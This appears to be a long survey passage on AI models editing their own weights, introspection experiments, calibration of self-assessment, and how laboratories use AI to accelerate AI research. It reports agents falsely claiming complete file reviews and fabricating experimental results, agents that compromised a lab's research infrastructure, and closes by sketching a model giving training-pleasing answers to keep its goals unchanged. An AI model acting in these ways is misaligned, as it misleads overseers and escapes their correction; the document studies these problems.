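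With the same limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, the 27B model tested an edit and withdrew it. In a second session, a limit of 4,096 tokens made each test faster, so the model could run more tests. It submitted an edit that raised its held-out accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%. Fan and colleagues conclude that greater size improved "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". If so, part of the larger model's advantage was a general skill at running experiments, which it could also use on another network.

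For each smaller model, the comparison includes only one complete session on its own weights. The 27B model also often failed to find a useful edit, so a single session is weak evidence of how often a smaller model might succeed.

### How the 27B model found its edits

In the session with faster tests, the 27B model's graded answers showed that 80.5% had run out of tokens, while 96% of those that finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it often failed to finish. It then compared its average hidden state on finished and unfinished answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, which the model could weaken with the function it had been given:

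W ← W − α·u·uᵀ·W

Here W is a matrix (a grid of weights) that produces a layer's output, *u* has length 1, and α is the fraction of the output along *u* to remove. If α is 0.05 and a layer would have added 2 units along *u*, it now adds 1.9. Its output at right angles to *u* doesn't change.

The model first edited late layers, where the two kinds of answers differed most, but its tests mostly showed that this made it worse. It then guessed that the problem might begin in an earlier layer. It used 20 answers of each kind to find a direction at layer 8, and removed 5% of that direction. The results of all three of its tests favoured this edit, and the model submitted it.

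Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions in which the software checked any edit on practice problems that the model could not read. After seeing the result, the model could submit or withdraw the edit. It withdrew in five of the eight sessions. In three of these it had found nothing worth keeping, and in the other two the check showed a gain of only 0.2 points. It submitted three edits, which Fan and colleagues tested on 490 held-out problems:

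| Session | Edit | Gain in the check (points) | Held-out gain (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the time-step bias by 3 in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Reversed and strengthened one direction in the last layer's output | 6.6 | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

The time-step bias belongs to layers that keep a running memory of the text. According to the model, raising the bias makes this memory fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. With the edit from session 8, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. This drop is about as large as the gain in accuracy, so the edit may mainly have helped the model finish problems it could already solve.

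The check gave the edits from sessions 1 and 8 the same score, although one gained almost nothing and the other gained the most. This may be because the check used the shorter token limit. The model's decision to submit therefore didn't depend on accurately predicting how much each edit would help.

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Fan and colleagues say the model in use only got better over the sessions, because each submitted edit replaced a weaker one. But three unrelated edits would arrive in order of increasing quality one time in six by chance.

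### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails to help, the editor may have missed the cause, or there may be no simple cause to find. To remove this ambiguity, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of each model themselves. In the 27B model's copy, they replaced eight rows of one output matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that varied 200 times as much as the matrix's normal weights. The copy then solved none of the 200 held-out problems. The undamaged 27B model acted as the editor, and knew only that some values in the copy were corrupted. It worked as follows:

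1. It read the copy's hidden states and saw their values grow from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last. It guessed that the damage was in the earliest layers.
2. It edited those layers, but its tests showed no improvement.
3. It compared the largest weight in each output matrix it examined with the median size of the weights in that matrix. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162 for any other.
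4. It limited the weights in the damaged matrix and in layer 0 to five times the median. More answers ran out of tokens, so it dropped this edit.
5. It raised the limit to 15 times the median and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 matrices in early layers. Its tests favoured this version.
6. It also reset some other parameters, found that this made the copy worse, and undid the change.

The final rule reduces any weight above the limit to the limit and leaves the rest unchanged. In the damaged matrix, the median was about 0.007, so the limit was about 0.108. The largest random value, 10.1, became 0.108. The rule made the random values too small to do much harm, though it didn't recover the original ones.

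Fan and colleagues also tested the two parts of the repair separately:

| Version | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy with only the layer 30 matrix changed | 55.0% |
| Damaged copy with the full repair | 33.0% |
| Damaged copy with only the other 19 matrices changed | 0.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |

The model had therefore identified the right matrix but wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread, and its changes to 19 healthy matrices lost much of the benefit. Locating the fault mattered for the same reason. Limiting the weights in every output matrix would have dealt with the random values without any diagnosis, but it would probably have lost even more of the benefit by changing all the healthy matrices.

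The repair also worked on tasks the model had not used to find it. Across six sets of problems with images, the damaged copy solved 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%. The smaller models failed to repair their copies. The 9B model's code printed a figure that made the damaged matrix stand out, but the model didn't comment on it.

### Whether the editor had to be the same model

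The 27B model built a partly accurate self-model by measuring its own network and correcting its guesses with tests. This doesn't show that it had introspective access, because another model with the same tools could have received all of its known evidence, which consisted of graded answers, weights, hidden states and test results. This includes the hidden states because when a model reads them through software, an outsider can read the same numbers.

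The repair is even weaker evidence of introspection. The editor ran on undamaged weights, so its own internal states could not have shown which matrix in the copy was damaged. Knowing what is normal for itself might have helped, but finding the fault only required comparing a statistic across matrices.

Introspection is harder to rule out when the model edits its undamaged weights, because the editor then has the same weights as the network it is trying to improve. The model might have had private information about why it failed to finish, but its wrong guesses suggest that any such information was limited. A right guess could equally have come from general knowledge of neural networks or luck.

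To separate these explanations, researchers would need a different model of similar ability to edit the same weights with the same tools. Fan and colleagues report no such control, and no comparison with random edits. Ideally, each of two models would edit both itself and the other. Suppose model A raises its own accuracy by 6 points and B's by 4, while B raises A's by 5 and its own by 3. Both models improve A by 2 points more than they improve B, so A is easier to improve, and its larger gain from editing itself is not evidence of self-knowledge. If B instead raised its own accuracy by 5 points, the two models would gain 11 points in total from editing themselves and 9 from editing each other. That would be some evidence that models have an advantage when editing themselves, though researchers would have to repeat the sessions many times to distinguish it from noise.

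Researchers could also tell the 27B model that its weights belonged to another system. If it then did worse, that would show that believing the weights were its own had helped, perhaps by leading it to use what it already knew about itself.

### Evidence from the smallest model

Experiments on Qwen3.5-0.8B come closer to this comparison. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, had the small model edit itself, and also replaced it with a program that proposed random edits. The table shows the best results from several experiments on this model, including its scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

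| Editor | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | about 7% |
| Random search | 32.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 62.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.9% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.2% | 58.1% |

The Claude scores come from Kundu and the others from Ling and colleagues. The editors had different tools and budgets, so we can't tell from the table whether working on itself gave the small model an advantage, only that outside editors could do at least as well. The comparison with random search is also less favourable to self-editing than it looks. Under the same conditions, the small model's best GSM8K score was 31.9%, slightly below random search. On MATH-500 it reached 17.3% with the same number of attempted edits, while random search needed about 70% more attempts to reach 13.6%. The small model's highest scores came after Ling and colleagues changed how they presented the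 weights, and they did not run random search in that version.

The small model showed little understanding of its successful edits. In one case it multiplied some weights by −1.979, a number it had just read, and explained that it was removing an earlier multiplication by about that number, which would have required dividing. The edit still helped to raise GSM8K accuracy to 61.0%. Another explanation was only a sentence about the price of a chair, copied from a maths answer. When Ling and colleagues listed the weights by layer, 62% of the valid edits were in the first layer on the list.

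Such edits can work because the original small model fails to finish about 90% of its answers, often because it repeats itself. Almost any change that stops the repetition can let the model use abilities it already has. The best edits in that first layer changed how quickly the layer forgets earlier text, much like the 27B model's best edit. A successful edit of this kind is therefore poor evidence that the editor understands itself. The 27B model's record of measurements and tests is better evidence, but that model had a similar weakness to exploit.

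In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) replaced the language model with a fixed mathematical procedure that calculates edits from measurements of the running network. The procedure scored 0.373 on one weight-editing task, versus 0.284 for Claude Opus 5.5. It still needs information about the network it edits, but it has no information about itself.

### Letting the edited model continue

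Fan and colleagues kept the editor fixed, so their experiment could not show whether an edited model becomes a better editor. Ling and colleagues let the small model continue editing with its edited weights. On GSM8K, it did not clearly outperform an editor that kept its original weights. The best runs improved for several more rounds, but typical runs made little further progress.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, tried the same thing with a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B. In each of five generations, the current model wrote eight possible edits. The software tested them on 500 problems that the model could not read, and kept the best edit if it raised the score. The edited model then wrote the next set. Accuracy on those problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points in the first four generations and none in the fifth. On a separate set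 of 500 problems, accuracy rose less, from 76.30% to 77.75%, perhaps partly because picking the best of eight edits favours edits that scored well by luck.

These results show that a model can still find useful edits after editing itself, but not that the earlier edits made it better at finding them. Zhang and Li report no run in which the original model, or a different model, wrote every edit. Without the first comparison, the later gains could come simply from more attempts and a longer record of what had already failed.

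## Tests of what models know about themselves

The weight-editing experiments left open whether a model has any private information about itself, and other researchers have looked for it directly. Such information is hard to detect because a model can describe itself accurately without introspective access. For example, it can correctly predict that it would refuse to help build a bomb, since nearly every commercial model would.

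### Predicting one's own behaviour

One solution is to give another model the same evidence and see whether the first still predicts itself better. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained two models on examples of the first one's behaviour. They then asked both to predict the first one's answers to new prompts, without writing out any reasoning. A typical question was what the second character of the answer would be. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was the more capable model overall.

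Even with this training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly only 49.4% of the time, up from 32.6%. The models also failed when asked about long outputs, such as a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer without writing it down, then report the property it was asked about. That would explain the failures on long outputs, since a model can work out one word this way but not a whole story. Predicting how an edit to its own code will affect hours of research is much more like predicting a story than predicting a word.

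*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a similar test, in which models had no advantage in predicting themselves. Each of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, was trained to predict its own behaviour when a prompt changes, but the other model predicted that behaviour equally well after training on the same data.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, mostly without special training. They used nine evaluations of behaviours such as reward hacking, or giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Each model predicted how often it would show these behaviours in different situations. The correlation between predicted and measured rates would be 1 if the model's predictions tracked its behaviour perfectly and 0 if they didn't track it at all.

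When the models had only a description of each situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they could read the exact test questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour about equally well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models seemed to be using general knowledge of AI assistants. The largest models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was to lower its estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points.

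Giving models records of their own past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, but a separate model that read the same records reached 0.28. This fits the experiments on self-rewriting agents, where an outsider with the code and results could do the improver's job. A record of a system's behaviour can be useful, but the system itself may be no better than others at interpreting it.

### Noticing a planted thought

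Another approach is to change a model's internal state without changing the text it reads. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models:

1. He recorded a model's internal activity on a prompt about a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity on prompts about other words. The difference served as a representation of bread.
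2. He told the model that researchers could plant thoughts in it, and asked whether it detected one.
3. On some trials, he added the representation of bread to the model's internal activity while it processed the question and answered.

A trial counted as a success if the model reported a planted thought before writing the word for it, and then named it correctly. Requiring the report to come first excludes cases where the model infers the thought from its own writing, for example by noticing that it keeps mentioning bread. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials with no planted thought, none of the production models reported one. Lindsey also checked that planting a thought didn't just make the model answer "yes" to every question.

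In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected the planted concept in up to 54% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 32%, depending on where in the network they planted it. Again, there were no false alarms in the controls. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it.

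Some of the controls weaken even this conclusion. At one setting that worked well for detection, planting a concept also led Qwen to report, in 29% of trials, that it felt as though it had hands. At many other settings, Qwen was as likely to report a planted thought in another model as in itself. The detection effect was clearly stronger than these false reports only at certain places in the network.

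Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third kind of trial. They planted no concept but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as a planted thought. When the models could choose between a planted thought, a manipulated prompt and neither, they still couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain these results. Singh and colleagues accept that models can't pass the original test by reading the text as an outside observer would, because the text is the same whether or not researchers plant a concept. But they deny that the test shows models monitoring their own states as such. By the broader definition used here, the models do seem to have some introspective access, but it is very limited.

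The tests may also underestimate the ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the internal signal that makes Gemma 3 27B refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, perhaps because training had taught it to deny having thoughts. False alarms also rose, from 0% to 7.3%, which would matter if a system used this ability to look for faults in itself. If only one run in 100 contained a real disturbance, about 92% of the alarms would be false.

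None of these experiments tested whether introspective access helps a model improve itself. A model that notices an oddity could infer that something is wrong, but it would still need to find out which part of its code or weights to change.

### Skill without self-knowledge

A model can also learn to do something well before it can describe what it has learned. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, was buying a washing machine, and his choices depended on weights for features such as noise and price. The model saw which choices were right but never the weights. The researchers then asked it to state the weights it was using.

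Early in training, the preferences revealed by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with those revealed preferences. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. This is some evidence that self-models can arise as a by-product of getting better at a task. However, smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well, but their descriptions never became accurate.

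### Calibration and discrimination

Improvement loops could use self-assessment more directly. Self-assessment is accurate in one sense if an agent's average confidence matches its success rate, and in another if its confidence is higher on the tasks it solves than on those it fails. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and solve five. Agent A gives itself a 50% chance on every task, which is accurate only in the first sense. Agent B gives itself 95% on the five tasks it solves and 85% on the five it fails, which is accurate only in the second.

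Agents A and B each solve half of their tasks. A gives itself a 50% chance on every task, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, meaning its estimates don't separate the tasks it solves from the ones it fails. B gives itself a 95% chance on the tasks it solves and an 85% chance on the ones it fails. Its discrimination is perfect, but its average estimate is 90%, which makes it overconfident by 40 percentage points. Someone who knew B's record could correct for this by treating 95% as a yes and 85% as a no, but no such correction could make A's estimates useful for predicting which tasks it will solve.

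Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and B scores 1.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the first, models estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were usually no better at assessing themselves, although more capable Claude models did tend to be.

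In the second experiment, a model was offered nine tasks in a row. It could decline a task, or accept it and earn $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that cares only about average profit should accept a task when its chance of success is above 50%. The models' decisions were roughly rational given some aversion to risk and their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing.

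The third experiment asked ten models for a new estimate after each step of a longer software task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve.

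### Judging before and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested when estimates of a model's success are most accurate. They gave three models 100 difficult software tasks and had a separate copy of the same model estimate the chance of success. The copy saw either the task and existing code before the work began, or the finished patch. In a third version, it had to search the patch for bugs before giving its estimate.

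The calibration error in the table is found by grouping similar estimates and averaging the gap between the estimates and the actual success rate in each group, so lower is better:

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Calibration error before | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
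| Calibration error after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error after a search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Kaddour and colleagues write that estimates made after the work were less well calibrated than estimates made before it. Their figures support this only for GPT-5.2 Codex. Claude's calibration was about the same, and Gemini's was better afterwards. All three models had better discrimination before the work, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Surprisingly, reading the finished patch didn't clearly help. A patch that looks sensible may distract the model from what makes the task hard. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. After reading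 a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Searching for bugs improved calibration for every model, but for GPT-5.2 Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount. A standard statistical correction improved calibration far more, reducing the error from 0.42 to 0.01. But a model can be very well calibrated and still, like agent A, be poor at telling its successes from its failures.

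In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and rate, among other things, their confidence, how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. The effort and ability ratings usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of about 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, though this somewhat overstates the practical benefit because they picked the best rating after seeing the results. Effort was most informative for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were more informative for recalling facts.

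Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on longer tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a prediction based only on the step number. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on the real outcomes of whole tasks can turn a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of success. An agent trained this way gets its self-model from external evaluation.

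### Where poor self-assessment matters

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved greatly in its main experiment, even though the models it used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, were both overconfident in the tests by Barkan and colleagues. Benchmark results guided the search, so an agent gained no advantage by overrating its own work. Accurate self-assessment is therefore not strictly necessary in a loop where something else evaluates the agents, though it might still have made this loop faster.

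Outside tests usually come after someone has decided what to attempt. If an agent gives itself a 70% chance on one of the $1 contracts but its real chance is 30%, it expects to gain an average of 40 cents but loses an average of 40 cents. An automated researcher that made the same mistake about a month-long project could waste far more, and the test at the end would reveal the mistake only after the researcher had spent the money.

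Agents also have to decide when to stop. Suppose finishing a project would cost another $50 and success is worth $100. An agent that believes its chance of success is 60% will continue, expecting to gain $10. If the real chance is 10%, continuing loses $40 on average. The Sonnet models' growing confidence on tasks they later failed could lead to this sort of waste. A fixed budget, like those in AIDE², limits the loss without requiring the agent to recognise that it is failing.

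The problem is worst when no outside test exists and people rely on the agent's report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

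The agent had access to the record of which files it had opened, so a lack of self-knowledge doesn't fully explain its inaccurate report. It may have failed to check the record, or its training may have rewarded reports that sound complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines cases where a user challenged a report and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of the disputed claims, though users may be especially likely to challenge claims of success.

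Research agents have similar problems. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced made-up or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its developers inspected. The paper also distinguishes invented numbers from real numbers that an agent attributes to the wrong experiment. Either error could mislead a later agent that uses the report to choose its next experiment.

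Having a model review its own work offers little protection against accepting failures. In the standard reviews tested by Kaddour and colleagues, 72% of failed patches received an estimated chance of success of at least 70%. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks and accepts any result with an estimate that high. It would accept about 50 of its 70 failures. Even if it also accepted all 30 successes, 37.5% of the 80 accepted results would be good, compared with 30% without review. A loop with no outside test would build its next version on all 80, including the 50 failures.

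## What is observed when laboratories use AI to build AI

At AI companies, people still do much of the checking that can stop an automated research loop from building on its failures. The AISI primer describes current practice in general terms and gives no measurements. Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas. People set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

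Anthropic and OpenAI have published more detailed figures about their own work. Both companies sell AI systems and benefit when those systems look capable, but some of the figures are unflattering.

### Which decisions people still make

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Use grew at every stage between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That share is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because one sentence can cancel an experiment that took thousands of lines of code to build. OpenAI states that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

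By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. To measure achievement as well as running time, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine sessions with a clear outcome, and found that success rates generally rose from January to July. But someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the success rate on long tasks partly reflects how well people correct the agents.

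Anthropic's results are strongest when a person has already set the goal. On its standard test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't measure how much faster a real training run would become.

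Claude has also run a whole research project, on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure of progress was how much of the gap a method recovered between the weak model's score and the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% over a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

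An outside test gave a less favourable result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This test covered one technique and the weak-supervision project covered one problem, so neither result is a good estimate of how well agents do research in general.

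Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and had each model suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the suggestion and what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

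Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This result makes it less likely that the judge simply prefers Claude's suggestions. It also shows why the 64% does not mean that researchers should generally follow the model's advice, since they don't know at the time whether their own choice is good or bad.

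Much of this judgement concerns the problem and the experiments rather than the AI system doing the work. In TasteVal, too, models used knowledge of the task to choose experiments efficiently. But laboratory staff also make some decisions that depend on knowing how their systems behave. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Capability scores alone would not have prompted an automated research loop to stop.

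### How much faster research has become

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that coding is only part of the job. Suppose a project takes ten days, six for coding and four for planning and review. If coding becomes 8 times as fast, the project takes 4.75 days, which is only about 2.1 times as fast, and planning and review take up 84% of that time. Human code review has in fact become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

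Kwa (2026) used economic models to estimate how the increase in code affected researchers' total output. If each line is as useful as before, all of the models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled that output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Staff estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim would mean AI assistance was as valuable as having every technical employee do everything 4 times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings.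 Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. METR has doubts about such surveys in general. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions.

METR later spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, making its own assessment. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

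METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It relied partly on an index that Anthropic uses to track its models' general capabilities. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

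*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate instead of 2 times, and AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7.

These figures suggest that AI can speed up AI research a great deal while people still supply most of the judgement. They don't show that it could do so without those people's knowledge of the systems they are building.

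### What the laboratory knows as a whole

A laboratory can predict facts about its systems that none of those systems could predict. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic shared data that included forecasts of a future model's metrics, internal benchmark scores, and information about each stage of training. If the laboratory is the "self" that improves, these forecasts are part of its self-model.

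The knowledge behind such a forecast can be spread across a company. One team might know how much a model improves with twice the computing power, while another knows that a new training dataset makes it worse at mathematics. A third might have found that the current model often overstates its success. Together they could predict a good deal about the next model, even if nobody in the company, human or AI, knows all three facts. But somebody has to combine the facts before making a decision, and at present people do much of this with the help of shared records.

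Agents can discover facts about a laboratory's training system that they did not already know. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging option caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Neither Claude nor the engineer had known the cause at the start. Claude found it by testing the system from outside, so the case involves no introspective access.

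OpenAI has evidence that its staff are starting to get technical help from agents instead of colleagues. Several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal technical support channel also declined. This may be efficient, but people also learn what others are working on by talking to colleagues. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." If people understand less of the work they delegate, a laboratory could produce better models while understanding them less well.

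Laboratories can be wrong or unsure about themselves in other ways. OpenAI learned that agents had compromised its infrastructure only when it found the evidence. Anthropic had trouble determining how much AI had sped up its research. According to Benzinga (2026), the company stated in its public risk report in August that AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were getting too easy to register further progress.

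*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2 and more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

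That threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. A company can therefore be unsure whether its rate of improvement has doubled, even with far more information about itself than any of its models has.

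### No second laboratory to compare

METR had no otherwise identical company working without AI to compare with Anthropic, so it compared Anthropic with its own past, when the company had fewer staff, less computing power and different training methods. METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so its 80% figure is a guess about the present rather than a measurement.

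Even a sudden change inside a company doesn't create a clean comparison. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that decline, so total computing in this part of its research hardly changed. Because researchers moved to different work, the restriction doesn't show what the company could do without Astra.

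The published data are even less informative about self-models. No company reports comparing research agents given accurate information about themselves with a matched group denied it. OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher, for instance, reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown a great deal, and the count does not measure what the agents knew about themselves.

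Companies also withhold information. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of what might slow research down. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's finding that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration. Full publication would still leave some questions open, because METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

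### Two kinds of situational awareness

An agent doing research inside a company benefits from some facts about its circumstances. Information that it has $50 of computing left lets it run one careful experiment instead of starting ten that it cannot finish. Information about which model it is and which tools it has lets it avoid planning work it cannot do. The 2B model that denied having weights to edit lacked this kind of information. Engineers can usually put it in the agent's instructions, so the agent doesn't have to work it out.

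Other facts concern whether somebody is training or scoring the system, and what will happen as a result. They do little to help an agent write better training code, but they can affect its behaviour, sometimes for the better, as AIDE₈₅'s reminder about hidden data may have done. The two kinds of fact can be hard to separate, because a stated budget and a list of tools may suggest to a model that it is taking a test.

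Knowing about training can also lead a model to consider its own future. Suppose a model in training must choose between the answer it believes is right and the one it thinks will score well. It might reason that giving the second answer will keep training from changing its goals. A model could reason this way whether its goals are good or bad, and if they are bad, training might fail to correct them.

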